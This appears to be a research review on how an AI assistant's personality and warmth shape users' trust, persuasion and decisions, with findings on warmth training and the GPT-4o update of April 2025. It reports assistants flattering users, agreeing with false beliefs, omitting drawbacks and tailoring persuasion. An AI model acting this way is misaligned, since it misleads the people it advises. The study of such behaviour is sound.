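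None of these three studies compared a human-like design with a plainer one, and they had too few participants to detect any but very large effects. A study of shopping chatbots in the same review varied human-likeness, though participants judged screenshots. Relevant replies clearly increased people's intention to buy, while a human-like design made the chatbot seem more responsible. If relevance increases sales, an LLM may outsell a scripted agent just because its replies fit the question better.

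*Strategic Conversations* (Mauro, Di Bratto and colleagues, 2025) compared film recommendations from ChatGPT and Gemini. In early 2025, 95 people, mostly students at the University of Catania, asked one of the two assistants what to watch and then filled in a questionnaire. ChatGPT put more effort into building rapport, with remarks such as "Great choice!", and scored higher on emotional engagement and overall satisfaction. Gemini was more direct and scored higher on the quality of its recommendations and explanations. This illustrates that the more likeable assistant need not give the better recommendations, but the study can't show what the rapport contributed, because the assistants differed in many ways besides their manner. Both have also changed a great deal since.

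None of these studies uses an LLM to repeat the experiments with sales calls, used clothes or unsuitable portfolios. Such a repetition would also be harder to interpret. Hildebrand and Bergner could have the form and the chatbot recommend the same unsuitable portfolio, but an LLM might change its recommendation when its manner changes. This complicates experiments that give an LLM financial adviser two personas. An LLM could also adapt its arguments to each customer, or covertly promote a product, in ways that a fixed script could not.

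## Which personality traits users trust, and whether matching the user helps

A human-like adviser can be careful or careless, calm or anxious, and users are unlikely to trust all of these equally. A designer might look for the traits that most people trust, or give each user an assistant with a personality like their own. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly by asking people to rate an assistant. Only a few have checked whether the assistant's personality changes people's decisions.

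### Which traits make an answer credible

Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, tested each of the Big Five traits in chatbots that answer search questions. GPT-4 wrote plain answers to three questions: which landmarks to visit in Iceland, how to make garlic lemon spaghetti, and what happens in the film *Song of the Sea*. The researchers then had GPT-4 rewrite each answer as a person high or low in one trait would, aiming to keep the facts the same.

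Each of the 190 participants judged screenshots of three answers for a single trait: one high in the trait, one low and one plain. They rated how believable, accurate, trustworthy, unbiased and complete the information was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 7. In the table, the effect size *r* runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually call values above 0.5 large.

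| Trait | Credibility, high level | Credibility, low level | Difference | Effect size *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 | +1.72 | 0.87 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 | +1.02 | 0.63 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 | −0.19 (not significant) | 0.15 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 | −0.62 | 0.41 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 | −0.63 | 0.40 |

Participants found conscientious and agreeable answers more credible, and neurotic and extraverted ones less credible. Of these four results, the evidence is weakest for extraversion. Its p-value of .031 would not be significant after correcting for testing five traits, and the link between credibility and how extraverted each participant found the chatbot was only borderline (p = .06). Byeon and colleagues had expected extraversion to increase credibility, as it often does between people.

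Better answers probably explain much of the large effect of conscientiousness. The conscientious versions averaged 208 words and the careless ones 141, and the extra words added information. The conscientious recipe gave exact measurements, timings and alternative ingredients, whereas the careless one included instructions such as "chop up a few cloves" of garlic. The researchers adjusted for length in their statistical model, but word count doesn't measure precision or usefulness. It may be hard to make an assistant seem conscientious without also improving what it tells people, which would make this a more honest way to earn trust than most.

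The agreeable chatbot called the film's use of Irish mythology wonderful, while the disagreeable one was dismissive about it. The published comparison is between these two extremes, so the effect of agreeableness may come mostly from rudeness lowering credibility rather than kindness raising it. The neurotic chatbot kept adding "okay?" and "right?" and worried about each step of the recipe, which readers could easily take as doubt about the facts.

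### How much personality people want

Rahman and Desai varied the strength of a chatbot's personality rather than its type. In their trip-planning experiment, people spent up to ten minutes with a chatbot whose five traits were all low, all medium or all high. The researchers used emotional stability in place of neuroticism, so the high version was calm as well as kind, organised, curious and talkative. The table shows the average ratings, with 50 people per version.

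| Rating | Scale | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1–7 | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
| Enjoyment | 1–7 | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to use it | 1–7 | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Intelligence | 1–5 | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Human-likeness | 1–5 | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |

The medium version scored significantly higher than the low version on all five of these ratings and on likeability. Rahman and Desai describe the pattern as an inverted U, with the best results in the middle. The evidence for a decline from medium to high is weaker, because the medium version scored significantly higher than the high one only on intelligence and likeability. Its 0.27-point advantage in trust could easily be chance.

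Some participants did find the high version too much. One called it exhausting and compared it to "a teenage cheerleader", and others thought it less authentic. These reactions fit the lower credibility of extraverted answers in the search experiment and the finding by Kadambi and colleagues that warmth adds little beyond a medium level.

The low version is harder to interpret because it was careless, unfriendly and anxious as well as reserved, and any of these traits could have lowered trust in it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a plain, quiet assistant would do badly if it were also careful and calm. People who adjust one trait at a time might well prefer high conscientiousness with low extraversion, a combination that Rahman and Desai did not test.

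### Whether people prefer assistants like themselves

People tend to like others who resemble them. The *similarity-attraction hypothesis* extends this to personality, predicting that extraverts will prefer extraverted companions and introverts will prefer introverted ones. If the prediction holds for machines, no single personality is best for everybody.

Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) randomly paired 48 dominant or submissive people with a dominant or submissive computer. Participants recognised the computer's personality, and the researchers concluded that people respond to a computer's personality as they would to a similar one in a human. Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee later used synthetic voices that sounded extraverted or introverted. According to Rahman and colleagues, people rated both the voice and what it said more highly when the voice matched their own personality. The content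 ratings are more relevant to advice, since they suggest that the same information can seem better when the voice's personality matches the listener's.

Later results were mixed. Rahman and Desai's review of them includes several successes:

- Shumanov and Johnson found that customers were more engaged and more willing to buy when a customer service agent's extraversion was similar to their own.
- Gnewuch and colleagues found that people disclosed more to an agent that was about as dominant as they were.
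- Kuhail and colleagues tried matching three traits in a chatbot that gave advice, and found effects mainly for extraversion.

However, Isbister and Nass found that people tended to prefer a character whose personality complemented their own, and Spagnolli and colleagues found no significant benefit from matching a health assistant's personality to the user's.

People may differ in whether they like similarity. In *Do We Really Like Robots that Match our Personality?*, Craenen, Deshmukh and colleagues had 30 people rate 45 robot gestures. For 24 of the participants, ratings of the robot were significantly linked to how similar its personality seemed to their own. Fifteen of them rated it higher when it seemed more similar, and nine rated it lower. An average over such a group could show no effect even though most of its members cared about similarity.

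Most of these studies matched one trait at a time. Rahman and Desai instead measured how close each of their 150 participants was to the chatbot on all five traits:

match = 1 − √(sum of squared differences) / √80

Each trait is scored from 1 to 5, so the largest possible difference on a trait is 4, and the squared differences across all five traits can add up to at most 80. To get the match score, the actual sum is divided by 80, and the square root of the result is subtracted from 1. A perfect match therefore scores 1 and a complete mismatch 0. The average participant scored 4.1 for openness, 3.7 for conscientiousness, 2.6 for extraversion, 4.0 for agreeableness and 3.5 for emotional stability. The medium chatbot, which scores 3 on every trait, differs from these averages by 1.1, 0.7, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5. The squares of these differences add up to 3.11, which gives a match of 0.80. The same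 calculation gives 0.62 for the high chatbot and 0.34 for the low one.

Participants whose personalities more closely matched the chatbot's trusted it more (a correlation of 0.29). But as the example shows, the medium version matches a typical person best, and people may have trusted it for other reasons, such as its more moderate tone. Once Rahman and Desai accounted for the version, matching explained a further 2.5 percent of the variation in trust (p = .049) and had no detectable link with the other five ratings. The study therefore gives only slight support for fitting an assistant's personality to each user.

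### Matched style and tailored arguments

Rahman and colleagues tested whether matching the user changes what people decide, which the evidence above does not show. In their experiment, American investors ranked three stocks before and after an assistant built on GPT-5.4 argued for an assigned ranking.

The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation independently. With a *matched style*, the Trait Modulation Keys gave the assistant roughly the participant's Big Five profile, so a talkative person got a talkative assistant. With *tailored arguments*, the assistant adapted its case to the participant's job, age, income, household and values. For example, it might tell a nurse close to retirement that Company A's steady profits suit someone who will need the money soon. An assistant with neither kind spoke in flat, plain sentences and made a general case.

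All versions used the same company data and followed the same six steps, from announcing the ranking, through comparing the stocks in pairs, to a summary. Two other language models checked the transcripts and judged that the versions covered about the same amount of evidence.

Of the 240 participants, 113 changed their ranking. The table shows the share who did so in each group of 60, calculated from the published counts.

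| | Plain style | Matched style |
|---|---|---|
| General arguments | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| Tailored arguments | 55.0% | 63.3% |

Across both styles, tailored arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered from 35.0 to 59.2 percent (p < .001). Matched style raised it from 40.8 to 53.3 percent, a difference that was significant by itself (p = .044) but not after correction for the number of outcomes tested (p = .351).

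With tailored arguments, people's rankings moved an average of 1.48 places closer to the assistant's, compared with 0.98 with general arguments. With a matched style they moved 1.22 places closer, compared with 1.25 with a plain style. Even if the matched style prompted some people to reconsider, there is no sign that it brought them closer to the assistant's view than a plain style did.

Participants noticed the tailoring, rating the assistant's influence on them at 5.20 out of 7 when it tailored its arguments and 4.46 when it did not. Their ratings on the other seven measures, which included trust, likeability, intelligence and whether its advice was right, did not detectably differ. A company that relied on user ratings to check whether an assistant was swaying people would have missed the effect.

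The tailoring did not make the recommendation more suitable, because the researchers assigned the assistant's ranking without regard to the participant. The assistant could have told one nurse that her circumstances favoured Company A and another in the same position that hers favoured Company C. Real assistants increasingly have the information to tailor advice to a user's circumstances. In June 2026, for instance, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets ChatGPT users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories".

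However, tailoring did not affect every measure of participants' decisions. Participants rated how likely they were to invest in each stock from 0 to 100. The gap between their ratings of the assistant's top and bottom choices shifted in the assistant's favour by about 27 points, whether or not the assistant tailored its arguments. Tailoring may mainly have changed the order of stocks that people already rated about equally. Participants had no money at stake.

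### How strong the evidence against matching is

An assistant's style may still influence decisions, because the experiment compared a style change that participants barely noticed with an obvious change in argument. On a seven-point scale, matching the style increased participants' sense that the assistant communicated in a way suited to them by 0.51 points, whereas tailoring the arguments increased their sense that its recommendations suited their situation by 2.18 points.

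The study was also too small to settle the question. If matched style makes 12.5 percent more people reconsider, a study would need about 500 participants, roughly twice as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. This one compared the matched style with a flat style, not a mismatched personality, so even a clear effect would not have shown whether people responded to the similarity or just to a livelier assistant.

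Differences between participants are another reason not to measure influence by trust. People with less investment experience felt more influenced than experienced investors (5.14 against 4.29). More of them also changed their ranking (52.0 against 38.6 percent), although this difference was not significant after correction. Experienced investors rated the assistant as more ethical and sincere, yet tended to move less towards its ranking. Participants who began furthest from the assistant's ranking moved towards it the most, partly because they had more room to move, but they were also less inclined to think its advice was right.

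### Personalities that persuade without being liked

In *The similarity-attraction paradigm in persuasive technology*, Ruijten (2021) sent people automated persuasive messages in a dominant or submissive style. The dominant system was more persuasive, but people liked it less. Matching the style to the recipient's personality improved people's opinion of the system but did not make it more persuasive.

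Personality affected persuasion here, but not by making the system more likeable. A dominant style was probably more persuasive because it sounds more certain, which people may take as a sign of a stronger case. If an agreeable assistant softens every suggestion, users could enjoy its company but not act on its advice.

Genç and colleagues studied donations to charity. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the assistant's personality changed how trustworthy and competent it seemed and how people felt, but did not reliably change how much they gave. Pessimistic assistants made people feel worse and less attached to the cause, but people in a worse mood tended to give more, perhaps to cheer themselves up. A personality may have several effects on a decision that partly cancel out, and a study that measures only the final amount will miss them.

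Agreement may matter more to users than a similar personality. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Eder and colleagues that varied whether a model shared the user's personality and whether it shared their opinion. Only the shared opinion affected how people evaluated the model. They rated the models that agreed with them as the most persuasive, although those models changed their opinions the least. Some of this is unavoidable, since someone who already agrees has little to change, but it shows that people's impressions of how persuasive a model is can be a poor guide to how much it changes their minds.

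The strongest evidence for matching comes from advertising. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which advertisements matched to people's inferred personalities increased clicks and purchases. These are real decisions, so personality can be useful for influencing what people do. But the advertisers did the matching by choosing what to emphasise about the product, which is closer to tailoring arguments than to giving an assistant the user's manner of speaking.

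### Letting people set the personality themselves

A designer could let users choose an assistant's personality instead of guessing which one they want. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 with eight sliders for qualities such as decency, vibrancy and neuroticism. Participants discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and how to lead a difficult team. They set all the sliders before each conversation and could then change one after each reply.

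People wanted somewhat different personalities for different tasks. For the nightmare, 58 percent ended up with a supportive chatbot that scored high on decency, engagement, depth and helpfulness. For the deadline, 47 percent chose a similarly lively partner, but 38 percent preferred a calm assistant that scored low on most qualities other than helpfulness. This is a problem for matching an assistant to the user's personality only once, since the user's personality is the same for both tasks.

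After using the chatbot, participants rated their trust in it at 3.85 on average, compared with 3.57 for their trust in automation in general beforehand. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues attribute the increase partly to the chatbot's human-like warmth. The sliders may have had little to do with it, since the two ratings were of different things and no comparison group used the same chatbot with a fixed personality. A quarter of the participants also said that moving the sliders made little difference. The study did not measure any decisions, or whether people chose a personality like their own.

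### What repeated use might change

These experiments suggest that an assistant's manner affects how people rate it fairly reliably, but affects what they decide much less reliably. A more assertive style and arguments that fit the user's circumstances had clearer effects on persuasion than similarity to the user did. Personality may matter more when it affects the advice itself, as with an extroverted financial adviser that won more emotional trust while giving worse recommendations.

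But all of the LLM experiments described in this section involved one session or a few screenshots, and people's reactions to a personality can change as they get to know it. Extraversion reduced credibility in Byeon and colleagues' experiment, but they mention a study by Sarah Völkel and colleagues in which people came to prefer an extraverted health chatbot after using it repeatedly. People could also grow tired of jokes they enjoyed at first. Familiarity with an assistant's manner might also lead people to forgive its mistakes, or to feel betrayed by them.

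Personality could also affect decisions by changing how often people ask for advice. Rahman and Desai's participants were more inclined to use the medium chatbot in the coming months than the low one, by almost a point on the seven-point scale. Suppose two assistants each change the user's decision in one conversation out of ten, but the user consults the more pleasant one 20 times a month and the other five times. The more pleasant assistant would change two decisions a month, and the other would change one every two months, even though an experiment with a single conversation would find them equally influential.

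## How a personality changes the advice itself

Suppose someone tells an AI assistant that they want to put all their savings into their employer's shares. A cheerful assistant might praise their commitment and talk about the company's growth. A careful one might warn that they will lose both their job and their savings if the company fails. Everything in both replies may be true, but the cheerful one omits the most important fact.

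A developer can change an assistant's advice without meaning to, just by asking for a cheerful tone. Since an LLM writes tone and content together, an instruction to be cheerful makes gloomy sentences less likely, including ones the user needs. Newer models often reason before they reply, but the same instruction is usually in their prompt while they do, so it may affect their reasoning too. A tone that avoids friction can also lead an assistant to drop a correct objection when the user disagrees.

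### A cheerful financial adviser and a cautious one

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues had 31 people each use two advisers built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They prompted one adviser to be extraverted, agreeable and open, but low in conscientiousness and neuroticism, and the other to be the opposite on all five traits. They called the two "extroverted" and "conscientious", though the second was also meant to be anxious and disagreeable.

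Each participant played an investor described in a short narrative, such as someone who wants stable returns and regular dividends from well-established companies. The adviser asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four stocks, one at a time. The participant then ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in each, and repeated the procedure with the other adviser. A financial expert had already scored each stock by how many of the investor's three preferences it met, so there was a correct ranking.

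The researchers compared the two rankings using *Spearman's rho*, which for four stocks is:

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in position) / 10

A participant whose ranking matches the expert's exactly scores 1. Swapping only the top two stocks puts each one place off, which gives 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A completely reversed ranking scores −1, and random rankings average 0.

| Measure | Extroverted adviser | Conscientious adviser |
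|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert, all sessions | 0.122 | 0.26 |
| Agreement when the adviser had understood most of the preferences | 0.243 | 0.365 |
| Agreement when it had not | −0.286 | −0.025 |
| Intention to use the adviser (1–7) | 5.46 | 4.89 |
| Emotional trust (1–7) | 5.15 | 5.04 |
| Trust in competence (1–7) | 6.08 | 5.96 |

People's stock rankings were closer to the expert's after they talked to the conscientious adviser, but they were more willing to use the extroverted one (p = .005). The two advisers had identified the investors' preferences about equally well, so any difference in the rankings probably arose during the discussion of the stocks.

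Takayanagi and colleagues counted words from a standard list used to analyse financial texts. The extroverted adviser used more positive words, and the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. The researchers also read the conversations and found that the extroverted adviser focused on a stock's attractions and passed over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious adviser gave a more balanced account. Seven of the 31 participants described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident. They may have mistaken a fair statement of the risks for a lack of expertise. Some of the uncertain language may also have come from the instruction to be neurotic rather than from the risks of the stocks.

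The word counts are good evidence that the personality changed the advice. The evidence that it led to worse decisions is much weaker, because the researchers report no significance test comparing the two sets of rankings. A rough calculation suggests the difference could easily be due to chance. If participants' rankings were as scattered as random ones, the gap between two averages of 31 rankings would typically vary by about 0.15, and the observed gap was 0.14.

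The claim that people trusted the worse adviser more also needs qualifying. Across all participants, neither kind of trust differed significantly between the two advisers. Emotional trust was significantly higher for the extroverted adviser (5.24 against 4.71, p = .034) only among participants whose preferences both advisers had understood, and this was one of 14 comparisons.

A parallel study with 29 other people gives better evidence that participants couldn't judge the quality of the advice. One adviser knew the investor's preferences and the other did not. When the first had understood them correctly, participants' rankings agreed with the expert's at 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the uninformed adviser. Yet participants rated their trust in the two almost equally. If people can't notice a difference that large, they are unlikely to notice that a cheerful adviser has left out a drawback.

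### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested warmth separately from other traits. They had GPT-4o write warmer versions of ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations. According to the study's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, they told GPT-4o to express empathy, offer reassurance and use an inclusive "we", but also to "Preserve all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content without change".

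The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the new versions seemed warmer. The table shows how much more often these versions gave wrong answers than the originals.

| Test | Subject | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
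| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| MedQA | Medicine | 8.6 |

Warmth training increased error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points, after accounting for differences between models and tests. This is a large increase, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, but the average is the better figure to remember.

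In one published sample reply, the warm version of Llama-70B gave a soft answer to a question that called for a firm one. When asked whether vegetarian foods from shops commonly contain hidden meat, it said it was glad the user had asked and replied that many such foods "can sometimes sneak in hidden meat ingredients".

The harm from warmth also depended on what users revealed about themselves. The researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the assistant or the importance of the question. The gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the assistant. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

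The gap also widened when users stated false beliefs. The researchers added statements such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. Both versions made more errors with these additions, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

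Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned this association from human writing. People who want to seem kind often soften bad news, tell white lies or avoid contradicting a friend, so warm phrases tend to occur near accommodating ones. A model trained to produce more warm phrases may also produce more accommodating ones. Alternatively, human raters may have preferred warm replies to correct ones during earlier training. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

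### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so the researchers checked several other explanations for the warm models' extra errors. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

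In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. Cold models also made significantly fewer errors than warm ones in 79 percent of the comparisons. If fine-tuning on these conversations itself reduced accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too. When the researchers asked for warmth in the system prompt, without training, accuracy also tended to fall, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

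However, cold replies are also more direct, and practice at being direct might have helped the models enough to hide some of the damage from fine-tuning. A stricter check would fine-tune models on the original replies, without rewriting them in either style. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran this check on three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source, nearly ten times as many as in the earlier study. They also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that had warm replies and resembled the test questions.

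The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models on three of the tests that both studies used, calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Original replies to general conversations | Warm replies to general conversations | Warm replies to test-like questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 points | −5.7 points | −0.7 points |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 points | −6.7 points | −1.0 points |
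| MedQA | −5.0 points | −5.3 points | 0.0 points |

Training on the original replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones, so Shi and colleagues argue that the main cause is the mismatch between casual conversations and factual questions rather than warmth. This seems right for small models trained on that much conversation.

The earlier result may still be right. Ibrahim and colleagues let models answer the medical and misconception questions in their own words, whereas Shi and colleagues used multiple choice. A model that only has to pick an option has little room to soften its answer. The warm models in the earlier study also did well on multiple-choice questions, so the newer tests may miss much of the effect. The earlier study's cold comparison also used larger models and trained them far less, which would have done less general damage.

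The newer study itself contains evidence that warmth can reduce accuracy. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini prompts with increasing amounts of warmth, and its accuracy on mathematics problems fell steadily from 91.5 to 84.6 percent. A prompt that asked for warmth in every reply lowered the model's TriviaQA score from 73.2 to 62.0 percent. No training was involved, so a mismatch in the training data can't be the reason. With Llama-3.1 8B, the same prompt raised the mathematics score from 39.0 to 64.6 percent, perhaps because the long instructions led the model to work through the problems, but it halved the score on medical reasoning.

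The two studies suggest that warmth often makes answers less accurate, but that the size of the loss depends heavily on the model, the task and the method. Neither study trained a current leading model to be warmer, so the average of 7.4 points is not an estimate for the assistants people use today.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake with ChatGPT, which by the company's count had 500 million weekly users. In late April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was meant to improve ChatGPT's default personality. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

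OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI blames a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. The update used newer data, changed how the model handled memories of earlier chats and made more use of users' feedback, including through a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

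An invented example shows how a modest extra reward can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.80 and a flattering one 0.75, while users' ratings give them 0.60 and 0.90. With the main signal alone, training favours the honest reply. If users' ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the scores become:

honest reply: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.76

flattering reply: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.78

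Training now favours flattery, although the main signal still counts for four times as much as users' ratings.

OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent this. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the positive results. It later promised to add such tests and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release.

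OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed. The explanation is still believable, partly because it doesn't make the company look good. It also describes a problem that other developers share. If users prefer to hear that they are right, asking them which version they like will not reveal that a model has become too agreeable.

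### How people respond to flattering advice

Users seem to have this preference, even when the flattery makes them less fair to other people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had decided that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases on average.

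In a case described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and regretted the lack of bins. The problem with its reply was the feedback it gave on the person's behaviour, not its polite tone.

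Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In a third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a live model that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval, on seven-point scales.

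| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's style varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's supposed author varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In messages to the other person, half of the participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had not.

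Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering version. They rated its replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and said they were about 13 percent more likely to consult it again. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted its ability 6 to 8 percent more and its integrity 6 to 9 percent more.

The first experiment varied tone and content separately. Participants read a reply that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and that expressed either approval or disapproval. In either style, approval had a large effect on whether they thought they were right and whether they wanted to repair the relationship. The style itself had no detectable effect. In the second experiment, people trusted the AI less than a person, but whether they thought the reply came from an AI or a person made no difference to these judgments.

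This suggests that warmth is most dangerous when it changes what the assistant recommends. Making a sycophantic assistant sound more formal would probably not help much, and a friendly assistant might do little harm if it told people when they owed someone an apology. But the experiment covered only short replies about disputes, and a friendly manner may have more influence on other decisions or over time.

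The results have other limits. The experiments had no neutral reply to compare with approval and disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. The live chats were about real conflicts, but nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The study also measured intentions, and people who say they would apologise may not do it.

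The "dependence" in the paper's title is also based on what people said about using the model again. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about actual use in *LLMs as Oracles*. They analysed about 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people in a longer study and found that those who used sycophantic or biased models more often asked the AI to make personal judgments and decisions for them, such as whether to leave a job. People may not act on the decisions they ask for, but asking brings the assistant's advice into more of their choices.

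### Whether warmth must cost accuracy

A warm reply can still be accurate. An assistant could tell the employee who wants to buy their company's shares: "You've clearly put a lot into this company. I'd still keep most of your savings elsewhere, because if the company struggles, you could lose your salary and your savings together." This acknowledges the person's feelings without approving the plan, but it is difficult to get a model to do this reliably.

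*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models for both qualities separately. Another model played a user who pressured the assistant over five messages, for example by insisting that a colleague had missed a deadline on purpose. An automated judge then scored the conversation for sycophancy, such as agreeing without evidence that the colleague had acted deliberately. In other conversations, the judge checked whether the assistant had accurately acknowledged the user's feelings and respected their choices. An assistant that ignored the user's frustration could therefore fail the second test even if it judged the colleague fairly.

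With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but seldom cold. The researchers then tried a prompt that put accuracy first and another that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows how often two of the models failed under each prompt.

| Model and type of failure | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
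| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold or disrespectful | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, cold or disrespectful | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy prompt nearly eliminated sycophancy in both models but made them much colder. The balanced prompt removed more than half the sycophancy without making the models colder, and it did about as well on the two other models Pulipaka and colleagues tested. Warmth and agreement can therefore be largely separated without retraining, but not completely, since the accuracy prompt still produced 5 to 18 points less sycophancy than the balanced one.

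These failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers chose scenarios likely to cause trouble. They also adjusted the balanced prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The timing of the failures is more likely to carry over to ordinary conversations. Since 94 percent of the sycophantic failures came after the assistant's first reply, a developer who checks only David's first reply would miss most of them.

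Training can also reduce the accuracy lost when models are made warmer. In the study by Shi and colleagues, models trained on warm replies to test-like questions lost almost no accuracy, partly because this training prepared them for the tests. They had also not become much warmer on one measure of empathy. The same models' scores fell by an average of 15 points on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

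Shi and colleagues got a better result on honesty by matching the tone to the task. They trained the models to be direct about mathematics and law, professional about medicine, firm with users who wanted agreement, and warm with people who needed emotional support. The models' honesty scores rose by about 2 points on average. But in a separate test, they still gave the sycophantic answer to more than 90 percent of the questions, as the untrained models had.

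The choice of trait may also matter. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports an experiment in which 13 models played characters with different levels of agreeableness. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. But most of the models were less sycophantic when playing a character than when they had none, so a personality can also make an assistant firmer. A developer who wants a friendly adviser could try making it curious and sociable but not eager to please, then check whether it still mentions the drawbacks of an investment the user already likes.

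## Deference to assistants that are wrong or contradict experts

Bad advice from a likeable assistant does no harm if the user notices and ignores it. To find out how often users do this, researchers have built assistants to give false answers or argue against experts.

### An assistant that argued against the experts

In their flood-budget experiment, Yazan and colleagues told 407 people in the United Kingdom about Harborview, an invented city planning automatic flood barriers. To cover the project's risks, experts recommended a budget that would leave less money for other public services. Participants questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts. Before and after doing so, they said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' assessment from 0 to 100.

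The assistant used the same prewritten counterarguments with everyone. The plainest version answered each question in a sentence, added three bullet points and encouraged the participant to reconsider the budget. Warm versions also opened with praise such as "Great question" and used emojis. Versions with background references explained the same arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies. A nurse, for example, might read that flood sensors resemble the monitors beside a hospital bed.

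| Version of the assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 points | 60.3% (41 of 68) |
| Neutral, with background references | 4.4 points | 54.2% (39 of 72) |
| Warm | 4.0 points | 57.5% (42 of 73) |
| Warm, with background references | 8.2 points | 56.4% (44 of 78) |

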